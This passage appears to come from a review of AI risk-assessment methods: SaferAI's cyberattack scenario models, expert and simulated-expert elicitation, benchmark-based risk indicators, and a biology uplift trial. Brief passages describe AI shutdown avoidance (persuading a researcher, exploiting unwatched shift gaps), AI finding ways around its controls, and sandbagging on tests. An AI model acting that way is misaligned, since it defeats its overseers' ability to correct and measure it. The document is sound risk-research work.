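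The SaferAI team links the parts of a step in one of three ways. The table shows what happens when a step has two parts, with 40 and 30 percent chances of success.

| Link | The step succeeds if | Combined chance |
|---|---|---|
| AND | both parts succeed | 0.4 × 0.3 = 12% |
| OR | at least one succeeds, and the attacker can try both | 1 − (0.6 × 0.7) = 58% |
| CHOICE | the one part the attacker picks succeeds | between 30% and 40% |

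Getting into a network and running malicious code there is an AND. Two ways of getting in, such as deceiving an employee and exploiting a software fault, form an OR, because an attacker who fails at one can try the other. Murray and colleagues' example of a CHOICE is a thief who can send data out through the network or have an insider carry it out of the building. Trying one risks exposure and rules out the other. For any number of parts, with chances p₁ to pₖ, the formulas are

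AND: P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

OR: P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₖ)

CHOICE: P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

where each *w* is the share of attackers who pick that part. Using OR where CHOICE is right would raise the answer from at most 40 percent to 58.

The AND formula works only if each probability after the first is estimated on the assumption that the earlier parts have succeeded. The OR formula assumes that the parts are independent, which is often doubtful because a skilled attacker is good at most of them. If two ways in each work 40 percent of the time on average and are independent, at least one works 64 percent of the time. But suppose half the attackers are skilled and succeed 70 percent of the time by either way, while the other half succeed 10 percent of the time. The average for each way in is still 40 percent, but the chance that at least one works falls to 55 percent. With an AND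 link, the same mixture of attackers raises the chance that both parts succeed from 16 to 25 percent. Analysts can correct for this by adding attacker skill to the model as a separate factor that affects both parts.

### How finely to divide a scenario

An expert judging whether a state's hackers would get into a given network can draw on everything they know, including ways in that nobody has written down. Splitting the question into specific ways in loses some of this knowledge, because the list will be incomplete. Experts may also picture different methods when they estimate neighbouring steps, so their combined answers may describe an attack that couldn't happen.

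Small errors at each step also build up. Suppose an attack has three steps and the true chance of success at each is 90 percent, but the experts estimate 80. Their estimate for the whole attack is then 51 percent instead of 73. With twelve steps and the same error at each, it is 7 percent instead of 28, which is too low by a factor of four.

When a scenario divides an attack into too few steps, experts have to weigh several things at once, which makes their estimates less accurate. The result also doesn't show which part of the attack AI makes easier. Defenders want to know this to decide what to protect first, and evaluators need to know it to choose a test, since most benchmarks measure fairly narrow skills.

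Murray and colleagues keep the number of attackers separate from the number of attempts because AI could both tempt more people to try and let each of them work faster. They divide the chance of success most finely, but they split any of the 14 stages into specific methods only if AI helps with some methods more than others and those methods are essential to the attack. They leave a stage whole if attackers nearly always get through it, because splitting it would hardly change the result. They also tend to leave it whole for state attackers, whose methods are often unknown. If records show how often attackers get through a stage but not how, they advise using the overall success rate.

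These rules of thumb are sensible but leave a lot to judgement. Two teams could follow all of them and still produce trees with different numbers of steps, and the twelve-step example shows that this alone can change the answer.

### Other ways to find scenarios

A grid of actors, targets and routes can only combine items already on its lists. For instance, RAND's scale describes human operations, so it would not include an AI system attacking on its own initiative.

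In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) start from the AI system. They adapt a method that engineers use for nuclear plants and spacecraft, and they choose breadth over depth, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. Assessors work through a catalogue with four main headings: what the system can do, what it knows, what it has access to, and which parts of society or nature it could affect. They imagine each entry at its highest plausible level, with everything else unchanged, and consider what harm becomes possible. They then trace the steps between the system and the harm in both directions.

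Assessors have to consider harms that come from an AI system's incompetence as well as from its skill. In one of the paper's examples, an AI system makes slightly biased medical diagnoses. The errors add up, other hospitals adopt similar systems, and doctors adjust their habits to the system, until a whole group of patients gets worse care. This scenario has no attacker and no single moment of attack, so SaferAI's grid would not have produced it. Murray and colleagues do not claim that their method works for harms that build up gradually across society.

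Breadth produces a lot of material to assess. A catalogue of twenty entries contains 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, any of which might be dangerous in combination. Murray and colleagues call the resulting choice of scenarios systematic but "potentially overwhelming". Wisakanto and colleagues offer shallow and deep versions of the assessment, and for groups of three or more they advise assessors to work from known and imagined threats instead of going through every combination. Experts from other high-risk fields liked the structure, but the first user tests were of an early version of the tool that implements it. It's therefore unclear whether assessors who use the tool find important dangers they would otherwise have missed.

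Koessler and Schuett found more than 100 risk assessment techniques in finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, and picked ten that AI companies could use. One is the fishbone diagram. A group writes the harm at the head of a fish, draws bones for broad categories of cause such as equipment, people and methods, and keeps asking "why?" along each bone. In aviation, the harm might be a burst tyre. The group might find that it burst because the tyres didn't match, and that they didn't match because someone had replaced an old one with a newer version.

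For AI, Koessler and Schuett suggest using the diagram before a test to consider how a model might avoid being shut down, such as by persuading a researcher not to do it or by exploiting a gap between shifts when nobody is watching. The exercise is quick and cheap, but the diagram can't represent loops, such as two companies that each cut corners because the other does. To find loops, they recommend causal mapping, in which a group draws arrows between events and checks whether any lead back to where they started.

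Koessler and Schuett also strongly recommend classifying known risks, because gaps in a classification suggest scenarios nobody has considered. One existing scheme sorts global catastrophes by the system that fails, how the failure spreads and why nobody stops it, but mentions AI only as a weapon. They combine its categories in new ways to produce a scenario in which the food supply collapses because people relied too heavily on the AI systems running it. No classification is complete, so they advise companies to keep at least two.

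They doubt that fault and event trees are enough on their own for AI catastrophes, because the trees reduce interacting technical, economic and political causes to a sequence of yes-or-no events. This objection is fair for a race between companies but much weaker for ransomware, where criminals do have to complete a series of stages. The review covers how the techniques work in other industries but does not test whether using them finds more AI risks.

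### When the AI system is the actor

In a loss-of-control scenario, an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it. Murray and colleagues mention in passing that such scenarios have no baseline, which changes how an assessor builds them. The event can't happen without AI, so the baseline risk is zero and the uplift is the entire risk. The assessor can't express the uplift as a multiple of the baseline, such as "three times as likely", because any multiple of zero is zero.

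For each cyber scenario, the SaferAI team first used incident reports and crime statistics to work out how often attackers succeed without AI, and experts then estimated what AI would change. An assessor of loss of control has to estimate each step without such a baseline. The rule about history is little help, because the record is short and comes from systems weaker than the one being assessed. The assessor also has to replace the number of attackers with something else, perhaps the number of copies of the system in use and how often a copy would try to escape control.

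The defences in such a scenario are mostly the developer's own, such as monitoring and the ability to shut the system down. System-theoretic process analysis, one of the techniques Koessler and Schuett selected, fits this case well because analysts start with the unwanted event and look for ways the controls could fail to prevent it. Wisakanto and colleagues warn anyone drawing a fault tree that an AI system may find ways around its controls that its designers never considered, whereas a valve or a pump only fails in ways that engineers can study beforehand.

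Murray and colleagues expect their method to work for loss-of-control scenarios, because these also have an actor, a series of steps and a measurable harm. They have tested it in depth only on cyberattacks.

### Missing paths and the choice of experts

The most obvious weakness of SaferAI's selection is its preference for attacks that have happened before. Experts told the team that AI might lead to entirely new combinations, such as an AI agent attacking self-driving cars with a worm that is itself an AI. Murray and colleagues accept that their selection leans away from such cases, but argue that the models look only 12 months ahead and that new kinds of attack probably make up a small part of the risk over that time. That may be true of ordinary losses, but the argument is much less reassuring about rare catastrophes, and anyone who reuses the models later has to justify it again for the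 new period.

Missing paths within a scenario are harder to notice. Analysts normally add a small allowance for ways of succeeding that they have not listed. Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity, though they acknowledge that they have probably not found every path. In the earlier example of an OR link, an unlisted third way in with a 10 percent chance would raise the total from 58 to 62 percent, which hardly matters. But if AI raises the chance for that third way to 50 percent, the true total becomes 79 percent, while the model's total stays at 58. AI may make the most difference on the unlisted paths, since they are the ones that nobody used much before.

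A model's contents also depend on who is consulted. Koessler and Schuett warn that scenario analysis depends heavily on what the participants know. Four cybersecurity experts helped SaferAI settle the nine scenarios, and one expert reviewed each baseline model. When a reviewer proposed a different value, the team typically accepted it, so one person's view could decide a number. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend teams of assessors who first make their own estimates and then compare their reasons. If they still disagree, the highest estimate stands. This guards against complacency, but the final estimate will tend to rise with the number of assessors, even if none of them is biased.

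Murray and colleagues ran one check on their reviewers. They gave a cybersecurity expert a ransomware scenario with twelve probabilities, having falsified three of them and the written reasons for those three. The expert objected to all three, and the team concluded that the process works as planned, at least for cyberattacks.

| Stage | Team's real estimate | False estimate | Reviewer's response |
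|---|---|---|---|
| Running code | 50% | 85% | A little high; suggested 60% |
| Gaining higher permissions | 70% | 90% | A little high |
| Collecting data | 90% | 25% | Would not expect this stage to be much of an obstacle |

This is weak evidence. The team had warned the expert that some values might be false, which an ordinary reviewer would have no reason to suspect. Two of his three objections were mild. Murray and colleagues say that each response put him closer to the real estimate than to the false one, but when he called a figure of 90 percent "a little high", he could just as well have meant 85, which is closer to the false estimate.

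They also don't report what he said about the nine genuine estimates, which affects how strong the result is. If he objected to only three of the twelve estimates, he had a 1 in 220 chance of picking exactly the false ones by luck. If he objected to nine, he had a 38 percent chance of including all three false ones by luck. Even a perfect score from one reviewer on one scenario would be weak evidence about other reviewers, or about biology, where Murray and colleagues expect fewer people to know both the field and AI. The check also covered only numbers. To learn whether reviewers notice a missing path, the team would have to delete a stage or a way in and see whether anyone points out the gap.

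## How scenario models produce numbers, with benchmark scores as inputs

The baseline gives a scenario model an estimate for each step of an attack by people without AI. The assessor then needs to know how those estimates change when the attackers have an AI system. There are hardly any records of such attacks, so Murray and colleagues ask experts to imagine an AI system that can solve a particular benchmark task, and to estimate each step again. After the experts have done this for several tasks, an assessor can enter a new system's benchmark score and get a risk estimate without consulting them again.

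### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. A hundred criminal gangs each attempt a certain attack ten times a year. Half of the attempts get through the first step, 40 percent of those get through the second, and half of those get through the third. Each success costs the victim $1 million. The expected loss is

100 × 10 × (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5) × $1m = $100m a year

If the gangs had a certain AI system, experts would expect more gangs, more attempts, better odds on the first two steps and slightly larger losses:

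120 × 15 × (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5) × $1.1m = $297m a year

| Factor | Baseline | With AI | Ratio | Share of the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | 100 | 120 | 1.2 | 17% |
| Attempts per actor | 10 | 15 | 1.5 | 37% |
| Chance of success | 10% | 15% | 1.5 | 37% |
| Harm per success | $1m | $1.1m | 1.1 | 9% |
| Total | $100m | $297m | 2.97 | 100% |

The shares in the last column come from logarithms. In dollars, a factor's contribution depends on which factor changes first. If attempts rise from 10 to 15 while everything else is still at the baseline, they add $50 million. If they rise last, they add $99 million. Logarithms remove the problem because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its parts:

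share = ln(factor with AI ÷ factor at baseline) ÷ ln(total with AI ÷ total at baseline)

For attempts, this is ln 1.5 ÷ ln 2.97, or 37 percent. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* derives the same formula from Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages a factor's contribution over every possible order of the factors. The formula can also divide the rise in the chance of success by step. The first step accounts for 45 percent of the rise, the second for 55 percent and the third for none, so a defender would know that protection at the third step still works as well as before.

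In SaferAI's real models, the baseline is a world where AI can't solve even the easiest benchmark task the team uses. Most of the statistics behind it cover the previous two to three years, before criminals used AI widely. But GPT-4o solved 12.5 percent of one of the benchmarks in May 2024, so the baseline may include a little help from AI. If so, the models slightly understate the uplift.

### Choosing key risk indicators

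A key risk indicator is a measurable quantity that serves as indirect evidence for a number in the model. Indicators could come from uplift trials, reports of real incidents, or red-teaming, in which specialists try to draw harmful help out of a system. Murray and colleagues consider trials and red-teaming the most thorough, but their results apply to one AI system and soon go out of date. There are still too few incident reports. Benchmarks are cheap to run, and assessors can rerun them on the next system.

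A suitable benchmark is one that the best systems have not yet saturated, that researchers take seriously, and whose tasks resemble the step in question. To keep the work manageable, Murray and colleagues also want realistic tasks that they can rank by difficulty, and a scoring rule that doesn't rely on another AI system. The SaferAI team reviewed 24 cybersecurity benchmarks and used two.

Cybench consists of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, in which the solver typically breaks into a small program to find a hidden piece of text. It records how long the fastest human team took to solve each puzzle, from a few minutes to more than a day, and SaferAI uses this time to measure difficulty. The measure is noisy, since some puzzles take a long time only because they are tedious.

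BountyBench uses real security faults from programmes that pay people for finding them. It has no reliable measure of difficulty, so the team had an AI model rank the tasks in four ways and merged the rankings. A cybersecurity expert then ranked some of the tasks as a check.

Each factor in a model depends on only one benchmark. Cybench generally informs steps that involve cryptography or inventive use of tools, and BountyBench informs steps that involve exploiting faults in working systems. Neither tests whether a system can deceive people, although two of the nine scenarios start with phishing. For the phishing steps, the estimators have to guess a system's skill at deception from its skill at hacking.

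### What the experts have to estimate

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining numerical estimates, with ranges, from specialists. The nuclear industry uses it for accidents too rare to count. For each factor, SaferAI's experts consider about five benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty. For each task, they estimate what the factor's value would be if that task were the hardest an AI system could solve and the attackers had full use of the system.

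The "hardest" task a system can solve is one that it solves more than nine times in ten, as it does every easier task, while usually failing at anything harder. Murray and colleagues encourage the experts to consider what else such a system could probably do, because few attacks require exactly the skills the task tests. In the invented example, an expert might give the first step a 50 percent chance of success for a system that solves only the easiest task, 60 percent for a middling system and 75 percent for one that solves them all. Joining these points gives a curve that relates benchmark performance to the chance of success.

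The experts follow the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). It is a variant of the Delphi method, in which specialists estimate in rounds and see one another's answers between rounds. Each expert first makes an estimate alone and writes down the reasons. The group then discusses the estimates, everyone revises their own in private, and the organisers combine the revised figures mathematically. The discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence, not to reach agreement.

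For each number, the experts give their lowest plausible value, highest plausible value, best guess, and confidence that the true value lies between the two limits. For example, an expert might give a range of 44 to 74 percent, a best guess of 60 percent, and 80 percent confidence in the range. This format is meant to reduce overconfidence, because people tend to set limits that are too narrow when asked for a range at a preset confidence level, such as 90 percent.

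### The pilot study

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a March 2025 pilot of a short version of this procedure. In its scenario, a criminal group uses targeted phishing to get into a large American company. The experts estimated only one step, the creation and deployment of malware, which forecasters in another study had given a 25 percent chance of success without AI. The pilot used five Cybench tasks, which had taken the fastest human teams from 7 minutes to 5.5 hours.

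The experts estimated that the AI systems of the time would raise the chance of success to between 30 and 35 percent, and that a system able to solve even the hardest tasks would raise it to between 40 and 65 percent.

That last range is wide mainly because the experts worked in two groups that disagreed. One group argued that many criminals have limited technical skills, so a system that solves hard puzzles would help them a lot. The other argued that a puzzle is a neat, isolated problem, whereas developing real malware involves many connected ones, and that few criminals know how to use an AI system well.

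Discussion seems to have widened the gap between the two groups. On the fourth task, the three experts in the more worried group first gave estimates of 55, 40 and 60 percent, then 60, 55 and 60 after talking. The two in the other group went from 35 and 32 to 33 and 33. The difference between the group averages grew from about 18 percentage points to 25. With only five people, it's impossible to tell how much of the difference came from what the groups knew and how much came from people adopting the views of the first confident speakers.

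The study had other limitations. Seven experts answered every question, but Murray and colleagues excluded two of them for misunderstanding what was asked. The workshop lasted two hours, with 15 minutes for each task. The tasks came in order of difficulty, and some participants felt this pushed them to raise their estimate each time. Participants also wanted to know how well the company was defended, how long the criminals had, and whether the AI system could solve the task reliably or only once. The later procedure's nine-in-ten rule settles the question of reliability.

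### From ranges to a distribution

The computer needs a curve from which it can draw numbers, so the SaferAI team fits one to each expert's answer. For probabilities it uses the Beta distribution, which only takes values between 0 and 1. The height of the curve at a probability *p* is proportional to

p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1)

and a program adjusts α and β until the peak and the spread match the answer. For the expert who said 60 percent, with 80 percent confidence in a range from 44 to 74, α = 10 and β = 7 fit well.

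Numbers of attackers, numbers of attempts and sums of money have no natural upper limit. For these the team uses the PERT distribution, a relative of the Beta with a lowest value *a*, a most likely value *m* and a highest value *b*. Its average is

mean = (a + 4m + b)/6

An expert might think that gangs would most likely make 15 attempts a year, but perhaps as few as 8 or as many as 40. If *a* is 8 and *b* is 40, the average is 18, which is higher than the best guess because the upper limit is farther from it than the lower limit. In practice, the program sets wider or narrower limits depending on how confident the expert was.

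A Bayesian network then connects the curves. It is a diagram in which each point is an uncertain quantity and an arrow shows that one quantity depends on another. In SaferAI's networks, arrows run from the benchmark scores to the factors that depend on them. Each step of the attack also depends on the step before it. The chance that the whole attack succeeds is

P(success) = P(s₁ | B) × P(s₂ | s₁, B) × … × P(sₙ | sₙ₋₁, B)

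where *s* stands for success at a step, *B* for performance on the relevant benchmark, and the upright line for "given".

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 specialists, argues that such networks are useful because they make the dependencies between steps explicit and can be updated when new evidence arrives. Simpler models of cyber losses often treat the factors as independent or nearly so. But a full network needs a great many numbers, and experts find it hard to supply good ones. SaferAI therefore keeps its networks sparse. Analysts can use them to estimate the chance that an attack succeeds, but not, for example, how likely one step is once a distant one has succeeded.

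The last stage is Monte Carlo sampling, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. The program picks an expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's curves, multiplies the values and records the total. In the invented example, one draw might be 110 gangs, 12 attempts each, an 11 percent chance of success and $0.9 million of harm per success, for a total of $131 million. The next might be 140 gangs, 22 attempts, 19 percent and $1.3 million, for a total of $761 million. After many draws, the spread of totals shows how uncertain the estimate is.

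Taking all the values in a draw from the same expert keeps each total consistent with what that expert believes. For example, one expert might think AI will double both the number of attacks and the chance of success, while another thinks it will change neither. Their totals would be 4 times and 1 times the baseline, which average 2.5. If the program mixed their answers at random, half of the totals would be twice the baseline, which neither expert believes, and the average would drop to 2.25.

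Murray and colleagues sample values only for the quantities the experts are unsure about, and don't simulate random variation from year to year. The result therefore supports a claim such as "we are 90 percent confident that the average yearly damage exceeds $1 billion", which is weaker than a claim about the damage in any particular year.

### Human and simulated experts

SaferAI completed the full procedure with human experts for only one of its nine scenarios, ransomware against a small firm. It invited 43 cybersecurity experts to make the long series of estimates, and nine accepted.

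The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the cost of recovery, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. Part of the explanation is that a probability can't go above 100 percent, while an estimate of the number of attackers has no fixed upper limit. But the experts also had different ideas about what holds criminals back.

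Some said that technical skill isn't the main obstacle to joining the ransomware business. The ransomware group LockBit asked would-be partners for a one-bitcoin deposit, and a gang needs a name that victims recognise as a credible threat. Others thought that newcomers could start alone with old, freely available ransomware code. On the number of attempts, they agreed that AI could speed up the slow technical work, but some doubted that gangs would want the attention that more attacks bring. A better benchmark wouldn't settle either disagreement, because both are about how criminals organise themselves.

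The team also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from everyone else's, since that distance is a reason to be less certain. The correlation, calculated for each expert, ranged from 0.08 (almost no relation) to 0.8, with an average of 0.38. One expert apparently overlooked the baseline and gave a value three times lower. Another gave the same answer for every task linked to one factor. With nine experts, a mistake like this can noticeably move the average.

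For the other eight scenarios, the team used simulated experts. It had the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as each of five imaginary cybersecurity professionals, based on detailed descriptions of them. The model had to work out what solving the benchmark task involves, consider how an AI system that could solve it would help the attackers, and then give an estimate with a range. A human expert checked the results for implausible values.

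In the small-firm scenario, which allows a direct comparison, the simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average and never more than 15 percent away. Their estimates of quantities were up to 70 percent lower. These errors compound because the estimates are multiplied together. If the simulated estimates of attackers, attempts and harm were all 70 percent lower, the total would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 of the human figure, or less than 3 percent. The actual gap was smaller, but the human experts' estimate of the rise in total risk was in some cases more than ten times the simulated one.

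Nobody knows the true values, so it isn't clear which group was closer to them. But the simulated experts did make a mistake on some factors. They predicted less uplift from a system that could solve a harder task than from one that could solve only easier tasks, although their instructions said that the first system could solve all the easier tasks too. The SaferAI team suggests that its ranking of the tasks may partly explain this. The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than people did, perhaps because the five characters were too alike. Their uncertainty did not grow steadily as the imagined AI system became more capable.

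Murray and colleagues report some earlier checks with better results. The simulated estimates generally rose with the difficulty of the benchmark, changed in sensible directions when the researchers altered the attackers' skill or the target's defences, and closely tracked those of one of two groups of human experts. These checks show that the method is fairly consistent, but showing that it is accurate would require cases where the right answer is known.

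### Results for the nine scenarios

To estimate the risk from the best AI systems of October 2025, the team had to turn the systems' scores into a "hardest task". The best BountyBench result it knew of came from OpenAI's o3, which had solved the tasks ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41. These ranks add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding the fifteenth would exceed 113, so the team treated the system as able to solve the first 14 tasks and nothing harder. In fact, o3 had solved only two of those 14, along with three much harder tasks. The experts' question assumes that a system that can solve one task can also solve every easier one, which is not always true of real systems.

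Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved about 20 Cybench tasks, so the team credited it with solving the 20 easiest. The human experts had considered only five tasks from each benchmark, which left large gaps in difficulty between them. For the experts' BountyBench estimates, the team used a task that it describes as thirteenth in difficulty but lists as sixteenth. If the list is right, the team should have used the task ranked third under its own rule, and the human estimates for 2025 are probably too high.

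With these inputs, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* finds that AI raises the expected yearly loss in seven of the nine scenarios. The increase is largest for phishing by amateurs. If an AI system could solve every task in both benchmarks, the estimated losses would be higher still. The results show no clear pattern by attacker skill, so they don't support the common idea that AI mainly helps beginners, or the idea that it mainly helps experts.

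The number of attempts per attacker is never the largest contributor, and each of the other factors matters a lot in some scenarios and little in others. Within the attack, AI helps most with getting in, running malicious code and doing the final damage, though this also varies greatly. The paired scenarios gave mixed results on whether AI lets attackers take on bigger victims. Those involving ransomware gangs showed no clear sign of this. The number of attackers targeting large infrastructure sites rose faster than the number targeting small ones, but successful attacks on the large sites increased less.

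In the remaining two scenarios, espionage by leading states and ransomware against large firms, the estimated risk fell. The simulated experts reasoned that current AI tools might slow skilled attackers down or mislead them. That is possible, but the SaferAI team also identifies a statistical cause. The simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, which can lower the average even when the most likely value rises. In an invented example, a baseline with a most likely value of 10 and limits of 5 and 40 has a PERT average of 14.2. If an expert then says that AI raises the most likely value to 11, with limits of 8 and 14, the average falls to 11.

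The same thing happened to individual factors in three other scenarios, but increases in other factors outweighed it. The models may therefore understate the uplift even where their estimates are positive. However, the team chose scenarios in which it expected AI to help.

The simulated experts' low estimates of quantities also affect the finding that no factor dominates. If they underestimate the rise in attackers, attempts and harm, but not the rise in the chance of success, then the chance of success will appear to account for too much of the increase in risk. The ranking of factors could then be wrong even if every probability is right.

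### What happens as scores rise

The best systems have improved quickly on these benchmarks. On Cybench, GPT-4o scored 12.5 percent in May 2024, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 20 percent, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 55 percent when Anthropic tested it on 37 of the tasks. On BountyBench, the best score SaferAI used was 12.5 percent, up from 5 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. All of these scores are at least a year old. Since then, OpenAI has judged that Astra meets its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, so the results SaferAI calls "state of the art" are out of date.

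When a system scores higher, the assessor moves to a harder task on the experts' curve, for which the experts have already given a higher estimate. In the pilot, this would raise the estimate for the malware step from 30–35 percent towards 40–65 percent. This is the design's main advantage over an uplift trial, which measures only systems that exist at the time.

The curve stops at the hardest task the experts considered, so once a system can solve that task, the model shows no further rise in risk. The human experts were also least certain about this end of the curve. Once the leading systems can solve the hardest task, the team has to choose a harder benchmark and ask the experts again.

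If benchmark answers leaked, the score and the estimated losses would both rise, even though the attackers would have gained nothing. The scenario also goes out of date. One well-known ransomware group has largely stopped encrypting files and now relies on threatening to publish them, which changes both the steps and the harm. The models include little about how defenders would respond, on the grounds that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster.

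### How far to trust the numbers

A total of $297 million looks far more exact than the judgements behind it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* presents its results as illustrative and advises against using the exact figures for decisions. The argument for publishing them anyway is that specific numbers show experts where they disagree, whereas two people who both call a risk "significant" may have very different things in mind. Numbers can also be proved wrong and then improved. For example, if a model predicts a tenfold rise in losses and crime figures show nothing like it, the model needs to be re-examined.

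The SaferAI team thinks the results are already useful for relative judgements, such as which defences to strengthen first. Relying on these comparisons is more cautious than relying on the totals, but the comparisons can also be wrong because the simulated experts treat probabilities and quantities so differently.

Wisakanto and colleagues use coarse bands to avoid false precision. Assessors rate a harm's severity from marginal to globally catastrophic and put its likelihood in a band that covers a wide range of odds. A matrix combines the two ratings into one of ten risk levels. To judge likelihood, assessors consider whether the AI system has the capability, whether someone would then misuse it, and whether the misuse would lead to harm. SaferAI instead estimates every step of the attack.

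Righetti estimates the annual risk of an engineered epidemic at 0.15 percent without AI and 1.0 percent with it. Both estimates would fit in a band from 0.1 to 1 percent, so an assessment using that band might record no change although the risk had risen more than sixfold. Yet Righetti's 90 percent range for the first figure, 0.02 to 1.4 percent, spans parts of three such tenfold bands. When the uncertainty is this large, a finer scale would imply precision that the estimates lack. Bands seem better for sorting many hazards quickly, while SaferAI's method seems better for measuring how much a new system adds to one of them. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "state of the art" risk modelling but doesn't define the term, and Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what it means.

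#### Factors that move together

Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they don't model the link between the chance of success and the number of people who try. In the invented example, suppose an expert isn't sure how useful the AI system will be and considers two cases equally likely. If the system is weak, there will be 100 gangs with a 10 percent chance of success, and if it is strong, 140 gangs with a 20 percent chance. The averages are 120 gangs and 15 percent, as before, and multiplying them gives $297 million. Calculating the loss in each case and then averaging gives about $314 million.

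An error of 5 or 6 percent is small compared with the disagreement among the experts. The method already accounts for part of the link between the factors, because they all depend on the benchmark scores and each draw uses one expert's answers throughout. A larger problem would be a cause that affects every model at once. Murray and colleagues give the example of an AI system that performs below its real ability in tests, because the testers didn't try hard enough or the system was sandbagging. Every estimate that depends on its scores would then be too low, and adding more scenarios would not help.

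#### Rare, very large losses

The experts give a range for the average harm of a successful attack. A few disasters can account for much of that average, and people find it hard to allow for them intuitively. If 99 attacks in 100 cost $1 million each and the last costs $200 million, the average is $2.99 million. An expert who pictures a typical attack would say $1 million, making the estimated total too low by a factor of about three. Murray and colleagues accept that their totals are probably too low where losses follow this pattern, and recommend modelling the extremes separately, which they have not yet done. This gap is tolerable for ransomware against small firms, but it would be serious for a biological attack, where the rare disaster is the whole reason for the assessment.

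#### Scarce data

Criminals don't publish their failures, and victims often keep quiet about attacks or never notice them. Published figures for the same quantity can differ widely. The SaferAI team uses wide ranges and expert review, which show the uncertainty but can't supply the missing facts. A purely verbal assessment lacks the same data, so the gap is more a reason to distrust the results of either approach than to prefer a verbal one.

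The models also assume that attackers have unrestricted use of the AI system. For a developer deciding whether to release a system, the estimates therefore describe the risk with its safeguards defeated. The team left safeguards out because determined attackers could still get round those of leading systems in 2025. The team suggests that, as safeguards improve, the models should include the chance that an attacker gets full access. If that chance were 50 percent in the invented example, and attackers who failed to get access were no better off than before, the expected loss would be halfway between $100 million and $297 million, or about $199 million.

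It is difficult to check the predictions against crime figures because AI systems and criminal habits change at the same time, and a rise in attacks could have many causes. Murray and colleagues think cyber uplift trials, which compare people with and without an AI system, are a better test. They want to use their models to predict the results of these trials and to publish the predictions before the trials begin.

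## Testing scenarios with people and in simulated environments

Uplift trials are one kind of scenario test. Assessors can also let an AI system attack a simulated network on its own, or put it in a staged situation to see whether it misbehaves.

### How an uplift trial works

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public uplift trial in a biology laboratory. The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and tested whether AI systems help beginners with the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

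Recruitment determines what kind of attacker the participants represent. Hong and colleagues wanted novices, so they accepted only adults with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. They advertised at universities, on social media and at community events around Boston. Of the 153 people who joined, 81 percent were undergraduates and half came from biological subjects. The participants were probably better prepared than a random member of the public, but a determined attacker might work harder or longer than people who signed up for a paid study.

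An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 participants to a group with AI and 76 to a group with only the internet. If participants had chosen their own groups, the AI group might have been mostly people who were already good at using AI. Random assignment spreads such differences roughly evenly, so a large gap in results probably comes from the AI.

Everyone took a four-hour course on using AI before the assignment. The AI group could then use the internet and the leading systems from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block those systems from giving dangerous answers. For the other group, the organisers blocked every AI tool they knew of, including the AI summaries in search results. The baseline was therefore an internet without AI, which is becoming rarer every year.

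The substitute for a pathogen was a harmless virus that carries a gene for a green fluorescent protein. The three core tasks, in sequence, were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Participants also had to learn to measure small volumes of liquid accurately and, separately, to measure the amount of RNA in a sample. The organisers gave them goals but no instructions, and had them pick their materials from a list that included useless ones.

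Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues registered their outcome measure, the result that would count as success, as completing all three core tasks. This prevented them from looking through the results afterwards for whichever comparison favoured AI. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each one came from. The researchers relaxed the success criterion for virus production after the trial ended, but before they knew who was in which group. Changing it once they knew would have been a serious problem.

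### What the laboratory trial found

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The difference is far from statistically significant. People with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group, but it narrowly missed significance.

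The difference between the groups did reach statistical significance among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, at 79.7 against 62.5 percent. But people who attend that many sessions are no longer a random selection. The researchers also compared the groups on four tasks. If AI made no difference to any of them, and the tasks were independent, at least one comparison would still look significant by chance about 19 percent of the time.

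Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model that accounts for differences in task difficulty and participant ability. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes a modest reduction in success and a large increase, though they put the chance of some improvement at about 86 percent. They added this analysis after the fact, so it carries less weight than the outcome they had registered.

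People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The steps are not independent evidence, though, because anyone who gets stuck early also misses the later ones. The clearest gain in speed was in growing cells, where the AI group succeeded about six days sooner.

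Participants in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI system. Between the second and eighth weeks, those with AI came to think it helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

### How large an effect the trial could detect

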